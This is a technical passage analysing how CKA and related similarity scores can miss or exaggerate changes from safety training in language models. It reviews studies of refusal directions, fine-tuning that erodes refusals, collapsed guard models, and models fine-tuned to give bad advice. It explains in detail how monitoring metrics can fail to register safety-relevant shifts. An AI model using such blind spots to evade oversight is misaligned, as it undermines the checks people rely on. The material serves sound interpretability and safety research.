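Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in real models in *LastOPD*. They were training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-4B, and wanted to know which layers corresponded. Before this training, CKA between the models' middle layers averaged 0.98 and varied little between pairs of layers. Yet the small model solved 24% of the problems in a mathematics test, and the large one solved 83%.

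They traced the high scores to a few units with massive activations. The largest unit's average activation size was 47 times that of the median unit in the small model and 57 times in the large one. They then removed the top 1% of units from each model (20 of 2,048 and 25 of 2,560) and recomputed CKA. The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth in both models, but CKA between the last layers was still only 0.38. Removing the units lowered the cosine similarity between the models' activations, measured after projecting them into a common space, from 0.88 to 0.29.

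The massive units still matter for performance. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the activations that the small model had to imitate, it performed worse with every method that continued the imitation throughout training. With one method, the test score fell from 54.75 to 42.00. Removing these units before computing CKA helps when studying the rest of the representation, but the score no longer describes the whole layer.

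Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, removed fewer units. They compared GPT-2's activations on clean text with those on text containing typos, replaced words or shuffled tokens. Before computing CKA, they removed from both sets of activations the five units with the highest variance on the clean text. They report only the scores after this step, so its effect is unknown. This step would also miss a unit that becomes extreme only on the altered text.

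In their experiment, a typo can also change how the model splits a word into tokens and so move all the later tokens to different rows. Chan and colleagues cut the texts to equal length, but row 50 may still hold different words in the two matrices. They warn that for typos and replaced words, a low CKA is partly due to this mismatch. Replacing or shuffling individual tokens avoids the problem because the number of tokens stays the same.

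How much these effects matter depends on the model. Li and Subramani found activations as large as 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the models where a few components explained nearly all the variance, this coincided with such outliers. So when a low effective dimension reduces the small-sample bias, it is often because a few units dominate the score.

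### Which mean to subtract

So far, centring has meant subtracting the mean over all the inputs. A researcher can also divide the inputs into groups and subtract each group's own mean. This removes more, because the total covariance between units has two parts:

total covariance = covariance within groups + covariance between group means.

Subtracting the overall mean keeps both parts, and subtracting group means keeps only the first.

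Suppose half the inputs are texts about cooking and half are texts about law. Two models each have one unit that outputs 3 for cooking and −3 for law, and a second unit that outputs 1 or −1 equally often within each topic. The two models' second units are unrelated. If we subtract the overall mean, the first units have a variance of 9 and the second units a variance of 1, so CKA is 81/(81 + 1), or 0.988. If we instead subtract each topic's mean, only the second units still vary, and CKA is 0.

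The difference between topics hides that the models are otherwise unrelated, much as the constant did for models A and B in the four-input example. The overall mean is the right one to subtract when asking whether both models separate cooking from law, and the topic means are right when asking whether the models arrange the texts within each topic similarly.

Token position raises the same issue. If the rows are tokens from many texts, subtracting the overall mean leaves in any differences between first tokens and later ones. Subtracting a separate mean for each position removes them. In the example with the extreme units, this would turn the 10s into 0s and reduce CKA from 0.98 to nearly 0. It would also remove any real information about position that the models share.

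Batching can cause the same effect by accident. A program that can't hold all the activations in memory may process them in batches and subtract each batch's mean. If the batches are random, each batch mean is an estimate of the overall mean. But if the data are sorted by topic or language, subtracting batch means removes the differences between topics or languages.

Averaging ordinary CKA over batches also keeps each batch's small-sample bias. For the unrelated networks with 4,096 units, 50 batches of 200 inputs would average 0.95, whereas a single calculation on all 10,000 inputs would give 0.29. Averaging the unbiased HSIC estimates over random batches, then computing the CKA ratio from those averages, avoids this.

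### Formulas that leave out the centring

It is often hard to tell from a paper which mean the researchers subtracted, or whether they subtracted one. The short formula for linear CKA leaves out the centring, so applying it to raw activations gives uncentred alignment.

Chun and colleagues state that each unit has zero mean, then introduce CKA with an equivalent formula that contains no centring matrix H. Someone who copied only the formula would compute a different score. Chan and colleagues avoid this by writing out H and applying it to both matrices.

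Other papers name the score without giving a formula. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu made early use of CKA to compare a network with itself before and after further training. They trained image-recognition networks on one task and then another, and found that the later layers changed most. The main text describes CKA only as a similarity score between 0 and 1, leaving the details to an appendix. Their conclusion doesn't depend on CKA alone, because resetting the later layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task.

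Yang and colleagues say they used linear CKA, but they don't give a formula or describe the centring. The centring affects how to interpret their average score of 0.98. If they centred the activations, the massive units must vary in similar ways in both models. If they didn't, units with large but nearly constant values could have produced the same score.

Even a written description of centring can be ambiguous. Gröger and colleagues call HX "row-centered", although multiplying by H subtracts each column's mean. A programmer who took the term literally might subtract each row's mean instead, as LayerNorm does.

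Murphy and colleagues note that several studies used CKA to compare networks with brains, or to train networks to resemble them, without specifying that they used the debiased version. For a wide layer and a few hundred inputs, the score can be 0.95 without debiasing and 0 with it.

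## Can a centred score miss what safety training changed?

More inputs and a debiased estimator fix many of the distortions above, but neither helps if centring removes what training changed. This happens when training adds the same vector to a layer's activations on every prompt in the comparison.

### A shift on every prompt

Suppose training adds the same vector v to every row of a layer's activation matrix X, giving Y = X + 1vᵀ. Since H1 = 0, the centred matrices HX and HY are identical. CKA is therefore 1 however long v is, provided the activations vary between prompts (otherwise the score is 0/0). Debiased and Gaussian CKA are also 1.

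This also matters when CKA is a training target. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) uses linear CKA to keep the activations of a compressed language model close to those of the original. If compression shifts all of a layer's activations by the same vector, the CKA target does not correct the shift.

### Harmful prompts alone or a mixture

Developers usually want safety training to change how a model handles harmful requests and to leave everything else alone. Suppose it adds v on harmful prompts only. Let z be a list with a 1 for each harmful prompt and a 0 for each harmless one. Then Y = X + zvᵀ and

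HY = HX + (Hz)vᵀ.

If every prompt in the set is harmful, z is constant, Hz is zero and CKA is again 1, so the score completely misses this kind of change. If only a share p of the prompts is harmful, the entries of Hz are 1 − p for harmful prompts and −p for harmless ones. Training has then shifted the representations of harmful prompts by v relative to those of harmless ones, and centring keeps that shift.

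Even with a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a centred score can miss most of the change from safety training. Suppose that before training, the activations vary in r = 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1, and have the same distribution for harmful and harmless prompts. Training then shifts the activations for harmful prompts by δ standard deviations along one direction. Assume that half of the prompts are harmful and that the set is large enough to ignore sampling error.

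The covariance between old and new activations is still 1 in each direction, because the shift is unrelated to the old activations. The variance of the new activations along the shifted direction is 1 + δ²/4, where δ²/4 comes from the gap between the groups. Putting these values into the covariance formula for linear CKA gives

CKA = r / (√r · √(r − 1 + (1 + δ²/4)²)) = √(r / (r − 1 + (1 + δ²/4)²)).

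For comparison, a linear probe classifies activations by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the units. Here the probe uses only the shifted direction, with the threshold halfway between the two groups. If the activations are normally distributed, its accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below δ/2.

| Shift δ | CKA, harmful prompts only | CKA, half harmful | Probe accuracy |
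|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.985 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.898 | 98% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.508 | over 99.9% |

At δ = 2, the direction can be used to classify prompts as harmful or harmless with 84% accuracy, when previously it contained no information about this. CKA is still 0.985 because the other 99 directions have not changed, and most people would read that score as almost no change.

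CKA therefore depends heavily on the number of directions in which the activations vary. With δ = 4 and half the prompts harmful, it is 0.54 for 10 directions and 0.988 for 1,000. CKA also depends on the share of harmful prompts, p, because the gap adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance, and this term is largest when p is one half. With 100 directions, δ = 4 and 5% of the prompts harmful, CKA is 0.990.

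CKA is even less sensitive to a shift along a direction in which the representations previously varied little. Suppose the shifted direction has a variance of 0.01, while the other 99 still have a variance of 1. A shift of four standard deviations is then a distance of only 0.4. CKA on the half-harmful set is 0.99999, even though the probe is still 98% accurate.

The base model may already separate the two groups. If they start 2 standard deviations apart and training widens the gap to 4 along the same direction, CKA is 0.956, compared with 0.898 when the gap starts at zero.

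### Why leaving out the centring does not help

Centring hides the shift on harmful prompts. Whether uncentred alignment reveals it depends on the mean that both versions of the model share.

Take the harmful prompts alone, with δ = 4. If the base model's mean activation is zero, the uncentred score is

√(100 / (99 + 17²)) = 0.51,

where 17 is the average squared activation along the shifted direction (a variance of 1 plus a squared mean of 16). The drop from 1 is hard to miss. But now suppose both versions also have a mean of length 10 along another direction. The score becomes

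11,900 / √(10,300 × 13,788) = 0.9986.

The shift is the same, but the shared mean now contributes most of both the numerator and the denominator. In this example, the mean's length equals the typical distance of an activation from the mean. That is not extreme, since Adler and colleagues found relatively longer means in the last layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B.

On the half-harmful set, the uncentred score with this shared mean is 0.997, whereas CKA is 0.898. So leaving out the centring can make the score less sensitive even to the separation between the groups. Subtracting the old mean activation from the new one, which is possible because the units of the two versions correspond, works better here than either score. On harmful prompts it gives a vector of length 4, with or without the shared mean.

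### Large drops that change nothing

A shift in part of the data can also have the opposite effect and lower CKA without affecting what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some points stay in place and the rest all move by the same vector. As the distance moved grows without limit, linear CKA between the old and new activations approaches

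ρ(1 − ρ)D² / √(Σλᵢ²).

This is an equivalent form of their result. ρ is the share of points that stay in place, D is the original distance between the two groups' means, and λᵢ is the original variance along the i-th principal component. Neither the direction nor the distance of the move appears in the limit.

A very long move makes the gap between the groups outweigh everything else in the new centred Gram matrix. CKA then measures how much of the original geometry consisted of that same gap. In the safety example, the groups started with the same mean, so D is 0 and CKA would eventually fall to 0.

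To test this, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart. They then moved one cube in a random direction. The arrangement of points inside each cube did not change, and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly dropped below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of about 0.11). Gaussian CKA also dropped, except at a small bandwidth that they considered much less informative.

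They repeated the test on a network trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They took the activations for 10,000 images from the last layer before the output, then moved all the activations for one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the old and new activations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image far enough also lowered the score drastically.

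High scores can be just as misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA with one another, although their image filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. Davari and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Ding and colleagues that removing low-variance directions can make probes much less accurate without a noticeable change in CKA. This resembles the shift along a direction with a variance of 0.01.

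In their last experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a network to reach chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The network's accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% when they raised the scores between all layers, and 85.4% when they lowered them all. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with little loss of accuracy. In the network whose layers they had made more alike, the retraining had moved part of one class far away from all the other images. Their theorem uses the same kind of move, though nobody had specified it for the retraining.

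Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they note that some of these changes may be rare in practice. But their results show why the size of a drop in CKA is a poor measure of how much behaviour changed. CKA depends on how large a shift is relative to the variance in the activations, while the effect on behaviour depends on whether later layers respond to the shift. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the shift, that layer's output does not change.

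### What safety training does to the activations

So far the shift has been an assumption. The main reason to take it seriously is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless prompts from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and for each token between the end of the request and the start of the answer, then chose the most effective of the resulting vectors. In all 13 models, the chosen direction strongly influenced whether the model refused.

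The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Centring preserves this difference if the prompt set contains both kinds, but removes it if every prompt is harmful, because the direction is then part of the mean being subtracted. Even when preserved, the direction doesn't show what safety training changed, because the base model may already have distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

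To see what each kind of comparison can detect, split the change in the activation on prompt i into

dᵢ = s + zᵢg + eᵢ.

Here s is the average change on harmless prompts, g is the additional average change on harmful prompts, and eᵢ is the change specific to prompt i. Centring always removes s. If every prompt is harmful, it also removes g and leaves only eᵢ. If the set mixes harmful and harmless prompts, the gap that g creates between them remains as well.

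*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. It compares Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their instruction-tuned versions on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. For each prompt, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation on the last token from the tuned model's. Both models received the prompts in the same chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends.

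Averaged over layers, 12 to 17 directions accounted for 95% of the total squared change on the harmful requests. After Nakamura subtracted the mean change, 76 to 80 directions were needed to account for 95% of what was left. The number rises because the mean change is a single direction that had made up most of the total. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, one direction was enough to account for 80% of the total. CKA on these harmful requests would ignore the mean change and reflect only the remainder.

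Both groups share most of the mean change (s is large in the notation above), so adding the harmless questions would not make that part visible. The leading direction of the change on harmful requests had a cosine of 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction. After Nakamura subtracted the mean change on harmless questions, which leaves g and eᵢ, the cosine rose to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. So g points roughly along the refusal direction, and a comparison needs both groups of prompts to reveal it.

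We can't conclude that safety training caused the large shared shift. The tuned models had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, and Nakamura attributes the shared part to leftover effects of the chat template, which the base models had never seen. The template can also distort the comparison. When only the tuned models received it, the number of directions needed to reach 95% was 2.0 to 3.9 times as high, and the same mismatch could lower CKA for reasons unrelated to training.

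### Why refusal training pushes prompts the same way

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for the shared shift on harmful prompts. Developers often train a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests paired with refusals, many of which begin with the same word. For the first word r of the refusal to prompt i, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

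−w_r + Wpᵢ.

The vector w_r contains the output weights for the word r, and Wpᵢ is the average of all words' output weights, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns them. Training moves activations roughly against the gradient, and therefore towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", w_r is the same for every prompt, so part of the movement is also the same.

Labunets measured how far this holds for real activations in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 60 harmful prompts, Labunets took a small training step towards a refusal and recorded how the activation on that prompt changed. The stable rank measures how concentrated these changes are. It is the total squared change divided by the part along the leading direction, and it equals 1 if all the changes lie along one line.

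The stable rank was about 1 to 3, so the leading direction accounted for between a third and nearly all of the squared change. At the seventh layer, this direction had an average cosine of 0.96 with the mean change and 0.56 with the refusal direction. So for these small steps, the largest part of the change was close to a mean shift across harmful prompts.

More varied refusals weakened the pattern. Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. With more opening words, the activations on refused prompts, measured from the mean activation on harmless prompts, spread over more directions. A harmful-only comparison would therefore probably miss more of the change when the training refusals all begin with the same word. The model is small, though, and Labunets measured each step on the prompt that produced it, whereas full training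 combines many steps from many kinds of prompts.

### Changes that depend on the prompt

Safety training also makes changes that vary from prompt to prompt. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then approximated each layer's new activations y as a linear function of the old ones x:

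y ≈ Wx + b.

The vector b is the same for every prompt. The matrix W − I, where I is the identity, describes how the change depends on the original activation, and it was this matrix that they analysed. If it has one dominant direction, the change is approximately

y − x ≈ b + (a·x)u,

where a and u are fixed vectors. Every prompt moves along u, but by an amount that depends on a·x. If a·x is large for harmful prompts and near zero for harmless ones, the result is close to a shift on harmful prompts only.

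Pan and colleagues found roughly this structure. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With supervised fine-tuning, a single direction was enough to describe W − I in the first ten layers. More directions appeared in later layers, and their number peaked around layer 20. The dominant direction predicted refusals well in the later layers, while some smaller ones responded to features such as role-play or hypothetical stories.

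An earlier study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), found a similar pattern in the weights. Safety fine-tuning changed them mainly along a few directions, which responded mostly to unsafe prompts. The pattern was clearer with DPO and with larger learning rates. This supports the view that at least part of the change is specific to harmful prompts, which a set of both harmful and harmless prompts can reveal.

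Harmful prompts need not all move in the same direction either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model can't do.

As a result, a harmful-only set with several categories can reveal a change from training that a set with one category hides. In the example with 100 directions, if the harmful prompts fall into two equal categories and training moves each by 4 standard deviations in perpendicular directions, CKA on the harmful prompts alone is 0.75 instead of 1. The drop would be smaller for real categories, because the directions in which they move partly overlap.

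Different training methods also produce different refusal directions. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful, and a preference method called ORPO. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from fine-tuning on explained examples.

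Such differences might barely lower CKA. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine between the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO fell to 0.72. Suppose two tuned versions of the model in the example each shift harmful prompts by 4 standard deviations, along directions whose cosine is also 0.72. CKA between them would be 0.98 on the half-harmful set and 1 on the harmful prompts alone.

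### Reading the average difference

Centring discards the average difference between two versions of a model, but when a model has been fine-tuned on a narrow topic, that average often reveals the topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice.

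They ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations across the texts. If a researcher computes CKA on these activations at any one position, centring removes exactly that position's average difference.

To interpret the average, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a model's activations and recorded which words it made more likely. They also used it as a steering vector to see what the fine-tuned model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the likely words included "Culinary", and the steered answers resembled baking manuals. For a model that had learned to prefer cats from training only on lists of numbers, the likely words included "cat" and "kitty".

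To check that they were not reading too much into such results, they had an AI agent work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. With the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the results, the best agent did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned activations along the direction of the average difference with the original model's values. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting unrelated text, which suggests that the shift was partly overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by representing cakes all the time.

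Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated document for every ten on the topic. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. In some cases the models also learned the intended facts less well.

Minder and colleagues tested whether they could interpret the change at the start of ordinary texts, and found few or no traces of the broad training that turns a base model into a chat model. This is compatible with Nakamura's finding that a mean change dominates the difference between base and instruction-tuned models, because Nakamura measured the size of the change, at the end of chat prompts, and a mean shift can be large without corresponding to any recognisable topic. For safety training that uses varied data, researchers may therefore be able to tell from the average difference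 that a layer has changed, but not what the model has learned.

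## What have centred measures shown in safety-tuned models?

Researchers have mostly used CKA to study what happens when someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model for another purpose. This fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful, and three studies from 2026 try to locate the damage inside the model. Two others apply CKA to reinforcement learning for reasoning and to unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. Neither topic has much to do with refusal. None of these five studies compares a model before and after safety training. A sixth does, but it uses uncentred cosine similarity instead of CKA.

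### Training a model to refuse

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B IT to refuse harmful requests, using 2,000 of them from the WildJailbreak dataset. This small model had already learned to follow instructions, so the study measures the effect of additional safety training rather than of tuning a base model. Chopra trained three more copies on logical inference (MultiNLI), maths word problems (GSM8K) and calls to software tools.

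For each task, Chopra ran held-out examples (100, or 13 for tool calls) through the model before and after training and took the cosine between each token's old and new activations. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model, and compared the resulting features in the same way. The averages at the end of training were:

| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
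|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

A cosine of 0.98 can correspond to a large change relative to the spread of the activations. Two vectors of equal length with this cosine differ by a fifth of that length, and much of the length may come from the mean. Adler and colleagues found that in the last layer of Gemma-2 2B, the spread was 0.66 times the length of the mean. If 100 directions shared this spread equally, a change of a fifth of the vector's length along one of them would be 3.6 standard deviations. If training made this change only on harmful prompts, a probe could identify them with about 97% accuracy from that direction alone.

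The lower cosines between features are harder to interpret. Chopra reads them as evidence that training rewrote specific meanings, and that this isn't visible in the raw activations. But two steps in the autoencoder could lower the cosine regardless of what the change in activations means. The autoencoder subtracts an offset from the activations, which may remove part of the shared mean, and it sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a small change can switch a feature on or off. Applying a random change of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop comes from the autoencoder.

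Chopra did use centring later in the analysis, to find the main directions of change. Chopra subtracted the old activations from the new ones, then subtracted the average difference. For safety training, one direction accounted for 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, compared with 20% at layer 22. Chopra then tested which features switched on or off when the activations moved along such directions, and concluded that safety training affects early layers more than the other tasks do. Because centring removes any shift that is the same for every token, this conclusion covers only the part of the change that varies between tokens.

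### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 worked solutions to maths, coding and general reasoning problems. They then gave each model 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. After the fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

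To find out where this happened, they computed linear CKA between the activations before and after tuning, at the last token of each prompt. They did so once for the 300 harmful requests and once for 300 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For each layer, they then calculated

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

A ratio above 1 means that CKA fell further on harmful prompts, which they take as a sign of safety-specific change. These are some of the results for the 3B model, whose layers run from 0 to 35. The last column gives a separate measure, the average movement along a "safety direction", with negative numbers for movement towards compliance:

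| Layer | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio | Movement along safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 | −0.76 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 | −1.27 |
| 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 | +0.28 |
| 28 | 0.706 | 0.730 | 1.09 | +3.19 |
| 34 | 0.501 | 0.524 | 1.05 | −16.92 |
| 35 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 | −16.42 |

The ratio peaks at layer 23. It is nearly as high at layer 6, but CKA barely fell there on either set, and Zhu and colleagues treat that ratio as noise. In the last layers, CKA fell substantially on both sets, which they attribute to the model adapting to a new answer format. In the 7B model, the ratio peaks at 1.50 in layer 17 and is below 1 from layer 21 onwards.

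The printed formula for CKA omits centring, but the paper's appendix states that both matrices are mean-centred first. Each set of prompts is scored separately and has its own mean subtracted, so both scores depend only on how the change varies from prompt to prompt (eᵢ in the earlier notation). The ratio therefore does not depend on g, the additional average change on harmful prompts, although a general loss of refusal could well take that form. A single CKA over all 600 prompts would have kept g.

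The ratio also depends on how varied the two sets are. HEx-PHI contains 30 requests in each of ten categories of harm, whereas Alpaca covers a broad range of everyday tasks. Suppose the activations vary equally in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless ones. Tuning adds the same amount of unrelated variation to both sets, with a variance of 4 along one of those directions. CKA is then 0.898 on the harmful prompts and 0.962 on the harmless ones. The ratio is 2.7, higher than the peak in the 3B model, even though tuning affected both sets equally.

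So a ratio of 2.27 does not by itself show that tuning changed the representations of harmful prompts more. A difference in variety between the prompt sets could explain the whole profile only if it were greatest around layer 23 and smaller in the layers on either side. This is possible, and measuring the total variance of each set at each layer would show whether it is the case.

A comparison with models that kept their refusals would also help. Zhu and colleagues tried similar tuning on Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B, and a different maths dataset on the 3B Qwen model. None of these runs met their criterion, which requires safety to fall while reasoning holds up. They give CKA profiles only for the two models that met it, so the same peak might also appear in models that kept their refusals.

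### Movement along a safety direction

The last column of the table above comes from a measure that keeps part of the mean shift. Zhu and colleagues took 520 harmful requests and ran each through the original model twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a compliant answer. The difference between the two mean activations, scaled to length 1, is their safety direction S. They then projected the change on each HEx-PHI prompt onto it:

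d = (new activation − old activation) · S.

Averaged over the prompts, d is the length of the mean shift along S, which is exactly what CKA on the same prompts ignores.

The two measures point to different layers. At layer 23, where the CKA ratio peaks, the 3B model moved slightly towards refusal on average. The large movements towards compliance were in the last two layers, where the ratio is close to 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute these to activations being larger at the end of the network. In the 7B model, the average movement was −7.1 in layers 15 to 19, which they chose for their high ratios, and −15.1 in the next four layers, three of which have ratios below 1. A researcher who relied on the ratio alone would have called these later layers less relevant to safety.

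However, they measured this movement only on harmful prompts, so it includes any change that also occurs on harmless ones. Nakamura found that harmful and harmless prompts share most of the mean change between base and instruction-tuned models. If the same is true here, much of the movement could also occur on harmless prompts. The safety direction also comes from a single refusal text used for all 520 requests, so it may partly reflect that text's wording.

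Zhu and colleagues tested whether this movement was linked to behaviour, using the roughly 100 prompts per model whose harmfulness score had changed. The correlation between a prompt's movement and the change in its score was 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. They conclude that prompts that moved further from safe behaviour also lost more safety. Movement towards compliance is negative, so a positive correlation supports this conclusion only if they subtracted the new harmfulness score from the old one.

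They also trained two kinds of linear probe. One classified prompts as harmful or harmless with about 98% accuracy both before and after tuning. This is good evidence that the tuned models still represented the difference between the two sets of prompts, although the sets also differ in style and subject.

The other probe used only the harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse. After tuning, its accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the more common answer, so Zhu and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of decision and not of perception. But the original 3B model refused so often that always guessing "refuse" was right 91.7% of the time. At layer 18, where the probe first beat this baseline, it was right 92.3% of the time, or on about two more prompts. With so little room above the baseline, the probe's accuracy couldn't fall far. The probe was also trained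 on fewer than 30 harmful answers.

Zhu and colleagues computed CKA from activations at the end of the prompt, before the models wrote any reasoning. Their scores can therefore reflect a tendency to start reasoning, but not what happens during it. This matters because the tuned models sometimes wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering. In the 3B model, 41.7% of these answers were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the others.

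### Do the layers that CKA picks matter?

Even an imperfect score could be useful for finding the layers to protect. Zhu and colleagues repeated the tuning with a penalty on the square of d in chosen layers, which discourages movement along the safety direction. They began with the layers around the CKA peak and then tried others:

| Model | Layers with the penalty | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
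| 3B | none | 20.3% |
| 3B | 20–26 (the peak) | 18.7% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% |
| 7B | none | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15–19 (the peak) | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% |

In the 7B model, protecting the peak layers restored the original level of safety, but protecting four more layers as well undid most of the gain. In the 3B model, protecting the peak layers barely helped. The model kept moving along the safety direction in later layers, so Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to nearly all the later layers with a ratio above 1.

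They take these results as confirmation that the ratio finds the right layers and that 1 is a meaningful boundary, but the differences may partly be chance. When they varied the strength of the penalty on layers 19 to 32 of the 3B model, the share of harmful answers was 7.7% at a strength of 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. There is no obvious reason for a medium penalty to work so much worse than a weak or a strong one, which suggests that results can differ by about ten points between training runs. They trained with one random seed and did not test a penalty placed only on layers that the ratio had ruled out.

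*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026), a workshop paper, similarly uses CKA to examine safety-trained language models after fine-tuning on harmless code, finance or medical data. CKA fell most in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance and in layers 18 to 22 for medicine, within the first 50 to 250 training steps. The proposed defence penalises the squared change in activations, with more weight on layers where CKA fell further. Combined with a second method that keeps outputs close to the original model's, it reduced the share of successful attacks to between 2.0% and 4.0%, compared with 4.5% before any fine-tuning. These figures are for both methods together, so they don't show how much the CKA weighting contributed.

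Both defences use CKA to select layers, but their penalty uses a measure that is sensitive to a mean shift. Because CKA ignores such shifts, a layer whose activations all moved by the same vector would get little or no protection, even if that shift weakened refusals.

### A CKA of zero

The lowest published score comes from guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts before they reach another AI system. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 instructions from Alpaca, again with no harmful content. They compared each model's final-layer activations at the last token before and after fine-tuning. Their Fisher score is the distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the spread within the two groups.

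| Guard model | Refusals | CKA with original | Fisher score | Distance between means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% → 15% | 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.83 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 |

Hossain and colleagues describe Granite Guardian's CKA of exactly 0.00 as a complete collapse of its safety geometry. That score could arise if the tuned model gave every prompt the same activations. CKA would then be 0/0, but programs often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid an error, which makes the result 0. Hossain and colleagues include such a constant in their formula for the Fisher score, though not in the printed formula for CKA.

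The other numbers fit this explanation. The distance between the means is 0.00, and so is the cosine between the old and new activations. In a separate plot of the same layer, the distance between the two groups shrinks from 20.39 to 0.04, so the activations may have been almost, but not exactly, identical. A genuine score this low would be surprising, because even unrelated activations would score about 0.14 with 64 prompts and an effective dimension of 10 on each side.

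If this is right, the zero means that the final layer had stopped distinguishing between prompts of any kind, which is a more general failure than losing the boundary between harmful and harmless ones. The model's answers are consistent with this. None of the 20 test prompts produced a refusal or a harmful answer, and Hossain and colleagues describe the output as incoherent. A model in this state is useless as a guard, but anyone reading its output would notice the problem without CKA.

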